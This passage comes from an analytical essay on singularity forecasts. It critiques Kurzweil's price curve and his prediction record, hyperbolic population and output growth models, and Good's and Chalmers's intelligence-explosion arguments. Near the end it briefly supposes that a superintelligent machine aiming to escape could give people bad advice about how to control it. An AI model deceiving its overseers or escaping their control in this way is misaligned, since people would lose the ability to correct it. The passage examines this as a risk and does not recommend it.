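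The calculation also leaves out recursive self-improvement by machines, to which Kurzweil attributes the singularity on the website for *The Singularity Is Near*. He gets the date from chip prices and total spending. If self-improvement works as he describes, 2045 could be much too late, and if it doesn't, even enormous amounts of computing might not produce a singularity.

### The price curve against actual prices

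Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer (about $6,000 after inflation) would perform 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion. Graphics cards are a better comparison because they were much cheaper for the same speed. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti cost about $1,200 and performed about 13 trillion, so $6,000 would have bought five of them, which together would still have been about 300 times slower than Kurzweil predicted.

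The 2005 curve was less ambitious but still too high, and the gap has grown. For 2019 it predicted about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, about 50 times what the same card offered. Nvidia's RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and performs about 105 trillion standard 32-bit calculations per second. That is about 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, a thousandth of the 5 × 10¹⁶ the curve predicted. Between the two cards, speed per dollar doubled roughly every three years, whereas the curve required it to double in less than one year.

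The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. Neural networks can often run on very imprecise numbers, and the 5090 performs up to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 4-bit numbers if it can also skip many of the zeros. On that measure the shortfall is about a factor of 30. It is fair to judge Kurzweil by this more generous figure, because his 2001 projection assumed that neural network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Adjusting for inflation would narrow either shortfall by less than half. But even by the generous figure, 2025 hardware had only reached the level his curve predicted for about 2020, and $1,000 still did not buy the computing power of a brain by his lower estimate.

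The software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the forecasts of several well-known futurists in 2022, recalls that when Kurzweil was writing, chip engineers widely expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and lecturers taught this to undergraduates. Luu argues that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism behind it. The sixth paradigm also did not arrive as Kurzweil described it, since processors are still made of silicon, not carbon nanotubes. Graphics chips that perform many calculations at once took over much of the work, which resembles a change of paradigm, but they did not restore the old rate of growth.

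Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was closer. In 2001 he expected them to match the brain by 2010, and one passed his estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in 2013. Governments could buy more processors when each one improved too slowly, and AI companies have since done the same on a much larger scale. So the AI progress he expected from cheaper computing could happen even if prices fell more slowly than he forecast.

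### The dates since 2024

Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to the publisher's description, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and become superintelligent in the 2030s, and by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, reports that he has repeatedly claimed an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029.

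Kurzweil's billionfold and millionfold figures measure different things, so the change from one to the other does not show that he lowered his forecast. The billionfold figure, from 2005, compared the machine intelligence created in one year with all human intelligence, while the millionfold figure is his prediction of how far people's own minds will grow. Daniel S. Smith, in the Times of Israel, quotes a passage from the 2024 book in which Kurzweil calls this expansion the core of his definition of the singularity. Kurzweil's 2005 definition already included it, describing human intelligence growing by a factor of trillions through a merger with machines.

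The 2029 date looks much more reasonable in late 2026 than it did in 1999 or 2005, though "everything" includes physical work, where robots are still far behind people. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass as human in conversation by 2029. The rules require long interviews, so fooling people for a few minutes wouldn't settle the bet.

The leading AI systems learned mainly from text that people had written. Nobody has reverse-engineered the human brain, which Kurzweil thought was the most promising route. But in 2001 he also described something like the current approach. Alongside brain scanning, he proposed training large neural networks to understand language. He predicted that computers would read and model what they had read by the second decade of the century, and suggested then giving them all of the world's literature. This is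 one of his best forecasts, and he based little of it on the price curve.

### From 94 per cent to 7 per cent

Kurzweil often cites his record to support his predictions. In January 2010 he told a blogger that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 108 predictions about 2009. He considered 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. In October he published a full review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), in which the number of predictions had risen to 147. He counted 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct, which is the source of the widely quoted 86 per cent.

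Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, found that independent graders were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, and more than half of the ratings were plainly "false" (Slashdot, *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*).

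Luu graded the predictions in a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited to support the 86 per cent figure. The predictions were for dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu thought 59 of them were clear enough to judge, and found four correct. Including some doubtful cases raised the score to 7 out of 62, or 11 per cent.

| Grader | Predictions | Share judged right |
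|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% correct or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 for 2009 | 30% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers (Slashdot) | 105 for 2019 | 24% of ratings true or weakly true |
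| Luu | 59 for 1985 to 2019 | 7% correct as written |

Some of this spread comes from grading different lists, and the forecasts for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. But even for 2009, the graders disagree about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil correctly wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes, but wrongly wrote that they would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. A grader who counts this as two predictions gives him one out of two, while a grader who counts it as one can call it "weakly true", or false because part of it failed. Luu required every part to be right.

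They also disagree about what ordinary words mean. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie describes how Kurzweil defended a forecast about displays built into eyeglasses by arguing that some existed and that he had not said they would be common. Luu rejects that defence because pilots already used head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialised devices can't make the forecast a success. Kurzweil did say that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he counted that forecast as correct too, although IEEE Spectrum found that the chips were still a niche product.

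The results also depend on how the ratings are combined. In 2020, 12 per cent of all individual ratings were "true", a figure often misread as the share of predictions that were true. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true" and 32 to "false". Averages rarely fall at either end of a scale, so this method is equally strict about both verdicts. He also thinks that the 2013 exercise had too little data, with about three ratings per prediction, and that readers of Less Wrong, the forum where Armstrong found many of his volunteers, are not reliable judges.

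A low score is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because the predictions were specific claims, not yes-or-no questions. Luu objects that most of the successes were dull. Kurzweil was right that the world economy would not collapse and that more people would receive cochlear implants, but neither prediction required a law of accelerating returns. Under the same strict rules, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil did about as badly as his peers. The engineer Steve Yegge scored about 50 per cent, but he made only nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years in his own field.

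I would put Kurzweil's true record much closer to the independent grades than to his own.

Kurzweil's grade for his own predictions depends on counting late ones as correct and reading his words very charitably. A single percentage also doesn't show which predictions failed. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that he tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and does much better on software. For example, he predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be widely used by 2019. Luu marks this as wrong because of the genetic algorithms, but the half about neural networks was probably Kurzweil's most important correct prediction.

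### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, but they expected progress to slow because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation.

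In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticising. He also argued that the genome has to contain the brain's basic design, and estimated that it holds only about 50 million bytes of information once compressed. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times, and that scientists can learn a pattern without studying every connection separately. This is a good reason to doubt that the brain is endlessly complicated, but the design may still be hard to work out, since a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

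So far, neither side has been right about how AI would progress. Neuroscientists still can't explain the human brain in the detail Allen thought necessary, which is consistent with his complexity brake but not with Kurzweil's timetable. But AI developers made rapid progress without that explanation by training systems they only partly understand. The complexity brake may still apply to medicine, because researchers can't replace the human body with something simpler.

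### Modis and the choice of milestones

Kurzweil also supports his law with a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, in which the intervals shrink steadily towards the present. Critics accused him of choosing events that fit, so he combined fifteen lists from different sources. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled one of them, objected that the lists were not independent and the data were too weak to support the conclusion. He also argued that natural growth processes follow S-curves, so rapid growth is a reason to expect a slowdown later.

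Combining fifteen lists reduces the influence of any one author, but it can't remove a bias that all the authors share. People know more about recent events and find them more important. Someone who picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10 will find a smooth acceleration towards the present, and someone doing the same in 1800 would have found one too. The chart is therefore much weaker evidence than the computing data, which uses recorded machine speeds and prices.

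### Technologies that stalled

Many technologies have stopped accelerating. Airliners fly at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde was retired in 2003. Kurzweil can reply that each such technology is a single paradigm at the top of its S-curve, and that a new paradigm will replace it. But he sets no time limit for the replacement, so no stall, however long, could count against the law.

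Kurzweil could also restrict the law to information technologies, where he thinks it can be measured most precisely. This claim is more reasonable, but much narrower than the one in his 2001 essay, which applied the law to all of technology. His forecasts about medicine and tiny robots also need the law to hold well beyond computing. He expects these fields to become information technologies as scientists learn to simulate and program biology. But a drug would still have to work in a human body, and testing whether it extends life can take decades.

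### Merger, longer life and abundance

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, partly because machines have two advantages over brains. He estimates that each connection in the brain performs about 200 calculations per second, roughly ten million times slower than electronic circuits. Machines can also copy what they learn, whereas a person who has learned French can't copy that knowledge to anyone else. People who added machine intelligence to their brains would get both advantages. He argues that civilisation would still be human, because the new intelligence would derive from human designs. People who chose to remain unenhanced would see superhuman minds as "transcendent servants".

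Kurzweil also hopes to escape the limits of the body. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls human bodies frail and predicts that people will be able to live as long as they want. He argues for abundance on the grounds that if information technology supplied more of what people need, prices would fall much as the price of computation has. In a 1990 passage quoted by Luu, he wrote that computing uses almost no natural resources and insignificant amounts of electricity. The claim about electricity has not held up, since large AI data centres need their own power supplies, and the falling price of computation has not made housing cheap.

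Kurzweil's forecast about life expectancy is probably the one furthest behind schedule. In 2001, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year annually within a decade. After that, people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. Luu found that life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, a slip of 18 years in 15 years. He had also predicted in 1999 that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year.

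The merger of humans and machines is also well behind schedule. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected robots the size of blood cells to be practical by 2030, with billions of them travelling through the brain's capillaries to scan it. Nothing close to this exists. He also expected virtual reality that feels completely real by 2019, but in the 2020 grading all the volunteers rated several of those predictions false.

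These delays matter for his optimism because he expects the merger with AI to make it safe for people, and his forecasts for the merger are doing much worse than his forecasts for AI. On his own schedule, machines pass human ability by 2029 and become superintelligent in the 2030s, but people may not connect their brains to them until 2045, so unenhanced people would have to live with more capable machines for up to sixteen years. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion of having a hand on the plug. He defended the computer scientist Bill Joy's view that dangerous technologies were feasible, but rejected Joy's call to give them up. If human-level AI arrives on time and brain interfaces take decades longer, people will need some other way to control superintelligent machines.

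## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

Kurzweil rejected equations that reach infinity on a definite date, but other researchers have found that such equations fit long stretches of human history better than steady exponential growth does. The best-known example predicts an infinite human population on Friday, 13 November 2026. As of early October 2026, that day is weeks away and the prediction has failed. The reason it failed matters because some economists think AI could bring back the process behind the prediction.

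### The population equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published the equation in *Science* in November 1960. Biologists usually assume that a larger population grows more slowly because its members compete for food and space. The three argued that people are different because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature. A larger population might then protect and feed itself better, and so grow faster.

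They assumed that the growth rate rises with population N as a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. The solution is:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had K = 179 billion, t₀ = 2026.87 and k = 0.99, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. Since k is almost 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, which corresponds to φ = 2 in Sandberg's equation. The estimate of t₀ was uncertain by five and a half years either way. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

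For the start of 1960, 66.87 years remain. Raised to the power 0.99 that is about 64, and 179 billion divided by 64 is 2.8 billion, close to the actual population of about 3 billion. The same calculation for other dates gives:

| Date | Equation | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 680 million | 720 million |
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
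| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| Mid-2023 | 54 billion | 8.06 billion |
| Start of 2025 | 96 billion | just over 8 billion |
| Early October 2026 | 1.7 trillion | a little over 8 billion |

The estimates up to 1950 come from a summary of the economist Michael Kremer's data on Equitable Growth's website, and the 2023 figure is the one Yakovenko uses. The equation fits the estimates very well between 1750 and 1950 but much worse for the year 1, where Kremer's figure is nearly twice the equation's. The 7 per cent error therefore partly reflects which ancient estimates the researchers chose.

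### Why the population did not follow the curve

World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. A larger and richer population no longer meant faster growth, because people who could afford more children chose to have fewer. Von Foerster and his colleagues had foreseen this possibility, writing that stabilising the population would require families of just over two children, though they expected this to take a deliberate system of control.

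The curve remained accurate long after the mechanism behind it had failed. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming* that the population was still above the curve's prediction in 1994, about halfway between the paper and its doomsday. Growth began to slow in 1968, but it was still faster that year than the 1.7 per cent the equation implied, and the population's lead over the curve took decades to disappear. A good fit to the total is therefore weak evidence that the process behind it still operates.

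Yakovenko refitted the equation with data up to 2023 and found that the hyperbola, which now reaches infinity in 2030, fits only from about 1700 to 2000. He then changed the forecast so that the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. Like the first forecast, this one depends on the formula he chose. The formula is symmetrical, so the decline mirrors the rise. At the recent pace of roughly 70 million more people a year, the population would pass 8.23 billion in 2026, four years before he predicted it would peak.

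### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's coalitions were a loose explanation for the acceleration. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) replaced them with an economic model. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) explains that in this model, more people produce more inventions, and in a poor farming world, better technology leads to more people instead of higher incomes.

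In a simple version, output is A × P^α, where A is technology and P is population. The exponent α is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. If income per person stays at subsistence level, population can grow only when technology improves, and it then grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α = 2/3, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

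If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea and everyone can use it, technology grows at the rate gP, where P is the population and g is a constant. Population then grows at the rate gP/(1 − α), which is also proportional to its size. This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1, derived here from assumptions about how people produce and share ideas.

The reason is that many people can use the same idea at once. Two farmers can use the same method of ploughing at the same time, even though they would have to take turns with a single plough. One inventor can therefore make the whole world more productive, and a world with twice as many inventors gets twice as many improvements.

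Kremer also tested the model by comparing isolated societies, which doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the peoples of Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger societies should have progressed faster during the thousands of years without contact, and Kremer found that they did. This is better evidence for the mechanism than another curve that fits the data, but it comes from only a handful of societies, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

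The fall in fertility broke only one link in this loop, because higher output no longer produces more people. More people can still produce more ideas, and ideas still raise output.

### Roodman's fit to world output

Population is a poor measure of the modern economy because incomes have risen much more than family size. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore fitted a similar equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE (*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, 2020).

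In his model the growth rate of output Y is sY^B + δ plus a random shock. B measures how strongly the size of the economy raises its growth, and δ allows for losses, such as buildings that decay or skills that die out. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so doubling output raises sY^B by about 46 per cent. In Sandberg's equation this corresponds to φ = 1.55, well above the threshold for reaching infinity.

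The shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and their effects build up. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for general readers, Roodman (2020) shows 20 simulated histories that all begin with the same economy. One takes off by 3000 BCE, while others have not taken off by 5000 CE. He had hoped randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained almost certain. Starting from the economy of 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. Other choices of data give medians from 2041 to 2060, and the same model applied to population alone gives 2175.

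Roodman calculates a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes. That number assumes the equation is correct and will stay correct, so it has almost no bearing on how likely an explosion actually is.

His own checks give good reason to doubt the equation. He fitted the model to the data before each date and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, high and low results would be scattered at random, but growth was faster than the model predicts during the industrial revolution and has been slower and steadier than it predicts in recent decades.

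The projected date has also moved. With data up to 2000, Roodman's median was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. An alternative series for ancient output, also ending in 2000, gave 2022, which has already passed.

Growth since 2019 has widened the gap. Without shocks or losses, the growth rate on such a curve is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left. On a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, world output would therefore grow by almost 9 per cent in 2026, about three times the actual rate.

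Like Sandberg, Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves something out, such as the time inventions take to spread, changes in people's behaviour, or the energy and natural resources that production uses. When he added resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy surged and then collapsed to nothing. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than standard theory suggests and could surge or crash. If the long-run pattern continues, he considers AI the most plausible cause of the next surge.

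He also has a good reply to anyone who expects the last century's steady growth to continue. In the economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth is steady because technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model. If output is also invested in improving technology, growth can accelerate. For example, say technology and all other inputs each start at one unit, output is their product, and each generation adds as many units to both as it produces. Output then goes from 1 to 4 to 36, whereas if technology stays at 1, output only doubles each generation. Economists can therefore explain why growth would accelerate, but their models produce steady growth largely by assuming it.

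### Hanson's separate periods of growth

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, fitted the same history differently in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He used estimates of world output going back about two million years. Roodman summarises the model as a sum of several exponential terms, in which the faster ones start so small that they take a very long time to affect the total noticeably.

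Suppose that one part of an economy doubles every 1,000 years and another, a million times smaller, doubles every 15 years. The second part is barely noticeable for two centuries and overtakes the first after about 300 years. To people at the time, this would look like a sudden revolution, though neither part changed its growth rate. Hanson identifies hunting, farming and industry as such periods, and suggests that output in the next one might double within days.

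Roodman's and Hanson's models predict different patterns of growth before an explosion. On Roodman's curve, growth should already be speeding up, so the slow growth since 1990 is evidence against it. In Hanson's model, growth is steady within each period, so a slow decade is little help in predicting when the next period will start. This makes his model harder to refute but also less informative. It relies on very few past transitions, too few for any statistical method to produce a reliable date. Growth in his model could reach infinity only through an endless series of ever faster periods.

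### Whether AI could repair the broken loop

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked how likely it is that world output will grow by more than 30 per cent a year at some point before 2100. He argues that a single theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. For most of history, higher output led to more workers, more capital and better technology, but it stopped leading to more workers after fertility fell.

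AI could change this if companies can turn money into labour. People don't have more children as their country gets richer, but companies can use extra money to buy chips and run more copies of an AI system. If those copies could do everything that human workers and inventors do, more output would again mean more workers, who would produce more ideas and more output.

Good ideas may also become harder to find. In Roodman's model, a number φ_A describes how existing technology affects the return on further research. From American data for 1930 to 2015, he estimates it at about −3, so each time technology doubles, a given amount of research spending yields only an eighth as much further progress. With his illustrative values for the other inputs, this decline isn't enough to rule out an explosion. Capital and labour also grow with output, so growth is unstable unless φ_A is below −9.

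If population instead grows at a fixed rate, the same stability condition moves the dividing line to about −1.6. An estimate of −3 then falls below the line, and growth settles at a steady rate. Whether labour responds to output can therefore matter more than how quickly ideas become harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a blog post by one of his colleagues, similarly argues that models with diminishing returns to research are consistent both with growth that has not accelerated since 1880 and with an explosion if higher output once again increases the number of workers.

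The argument holds only if AI replaces people almost completely. If 5 per cent of the necessary work still required humans, those people would eventually limit output however many chips companies bought. Energy, materials and experiments would also have to expand along with the AI labour. Past acceleration is not evidence that any of these conditions will be met, because no earlier technology could replace a person in nearly every job. Today's AI systems make the first condition much more plausible than it was in 2020, but they still can't do most physical work.

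### Nordhaus's search for early signs

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. In a paper first circulated in 2015, he argued that a singularity depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If the price of computing halves and businesses respond by buying more than twice as much, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and its rapid progress increasingly determines overall growth. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks and slower industries hold growth back.

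Nordhaus therefore checked whether productivity growth was accelerating, whether capital was receiving a rising share of income, and whether spending was shifting towards information technology. Most of the results were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

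His later work on ordinary growth supports the same conclusion. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, give a median forecast of 2.1 per cent annual growth in output per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At the median rate, output per person in 2100 would be about six and a half times its 2010 level. They stress that this range is wider than in earlier forecasts, but it still implies almost no chance of growth of 30 per cent a year.

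Nordhaus's tests are good evidence against the claim that a singularity was already visible in the economy in 2015, but they are less useful for warning of one far in advance. Suppose that AI-run production makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. In the first year it would add only 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. After five years it would nearly double the growth rate, and after eleven it would be larger than the rest of the economy. His data also predate today's AI systems, so the tests need repeating.

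### How far the ancient record can be trusted

Claims about acceleration over thousands of years depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates most later researchers use, joked that they had not pulled their numbers out of the sky, or at least "not often". The main sources are also not independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Where the two sources agree, it may only be because Maddison used McEvedy and Jones's figures.

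Estimates of ancient output are weaker still. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies a guess of 4 million people by $400 each, a conventional figure for subsistence. Maddison estimated incomes for only a few dates before 1500, and between those dates Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. This makes income per person fall after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe. Roodman found that raising or lowering all the older figures moved his median date by only three or four years. But that test changes the figures smoothly, so it can't rule out errors that would alter the shape of the curve.

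Researchers disagree about the shape of the population curve. Yakovenko finds simple exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene (2025)* finds hyperbolic growth from 10,000 to 5500 BCE, from 1500 to 700 BCE, and from 1680 to 1966. The two analyses agree fairly well only about the modern period, when population growth accelerated for roughly three centuries and then stopped accelerating.

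### What past acceleration can support

The evidence shows that economic growth need not be steady. Growth was far slower before 1700 than after, even if the ancient estimates are wrong by a factor of two, and Kremer's loop is a credible explanation for the change. Rich countries have grown steadily for 150 years, but that is a short part of the record and weak grounds for giving another great acceleration almost no chance.

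But past growth is not a reliable guide to the date. The 1960 equation was wrong about population within a few decades, and Roodman's median date has moved later almost as fast as time has passed. If AI does restart the loop, the timing will depend on when machines can replace human labour and how quickly companies can build more of them, and neither is included in historical population or output figures.

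The curves also can't measure danger. The collapse in Roodman's model shows that rapid growth could exhaust the resources it depends on, but this result depends on the assumption that people keep depleting them at the same rate relative to output. None of these equations includes what an AI system would try to do or whether people could stop it.

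## I. J. Good's argument that machines will design better machines

I. J. Good's argument concerns only the point at which machines begin to invent, which growth curves leave out, so it needs no historical data. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work.

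### Good's premises

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that later writers quote. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
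4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows almost by definition, but the fourth does not, because a machine that designs better machines than people can might still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers addresses this problem for the first generation. If people built the machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. The argument requires a further assumption for later generations, because each has to improve on a machine's design instead of a person's.

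Good's machine surpasses any individual, but thousands of people working together design today's AI systems. A machine slightly better than the best engineer could still be worse than a whole company at designing them. Running thousands of copies of the machine would largely solve this, but that takes a lot of compute, so even the first step of the intelligence explosion depends on hardware as well as intelligence.

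Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage. Chalmers left it out, as did the computer scientist Toby Walsh in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

Good's condition is hard to meet because people would need to trust the machine's advice about control before they had any other way to control it, and a machine whose goal was to escape could give bad advice. In 1959 Good had written that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. Doing so would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to do it reliably. He nevertheless opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building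 an ultraintelligent machine early.

Good wrongly predicted that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but his technical guesses were much better. He expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it would need to do an enormous number of things in parallel, even though computers were likely to send pulses about a million times faster than the brain. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks running on chips that perform many calculations at once. But like Kurzweil, he overestimated how much designers would first have to learn about the human brain or thought.

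### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers turned Good's argument into three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long. The extension premise is that AI will soon lead to AI+, and the amplification premise is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

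All three hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a government that bans the research. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the argument would then amount only to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

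One of his arguments for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He admitted in 2010 that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Progress since then has made the premise much easier to accept.

The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer has the same problem, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers thought machine learning was different, because developers could improve the learning algorithm and extend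 the training.

Walsh asked why that should happen soon. He pointed out that progress in learning algorithms had not been especially fast or easy, and that these algorithms often reach a ceiling on a particular task. Developers have since built much better systems by using larger networks and more training, so Chalmers has been closer to right so far. But the same methods may not work well beyond human level, especially for skills that systems learn mainly from human examples.

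The amplification premise contains most of Good's argument. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. According to the thesis, that machine is also at least 10 per cent better at designing intelligence, so it can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The successor can do the same, and so on. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

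It isn't obvious what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore gives a second version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires some ability (his main example is programming) that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability. Other abilities improve only if they correlate with this one, or with the ability to build systems that have them.

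This second version is more useful than the original because researchers can test programming ability directly. It also allows for an uneven explosion, in which machines could become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics while improving much less at political judgement or boiler repair. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are correlated for any explosion to matter, but he calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

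### Compounding gains and shrinking gains

The result depends heavily on the proportionality thesis. The table shows three chains of successors to a designer that scores 100 on some measure of intelligence. In the first, every generation improves by 10 per cent. In the second, each percentage gain is half the last, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. In the third, the gains also shrink, but more slowly.

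| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 | 155.3 |

If the gains stay constant, the forty-ninth generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If each gain is instead half the previous one, no generation gets past about 121.4, a ceiling that depends on the size of the first gain. Walsh gives a similar example in which a system improves itself infinitely many times without more than doubling its intelligence.

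The third chain has no ceiling, but it grows so slowly that it takes more than 600 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to reach 100 times its starting level. A critic of Good therefore needs to show only that the gains shrink fast enough, even if intelligence has no maximum.

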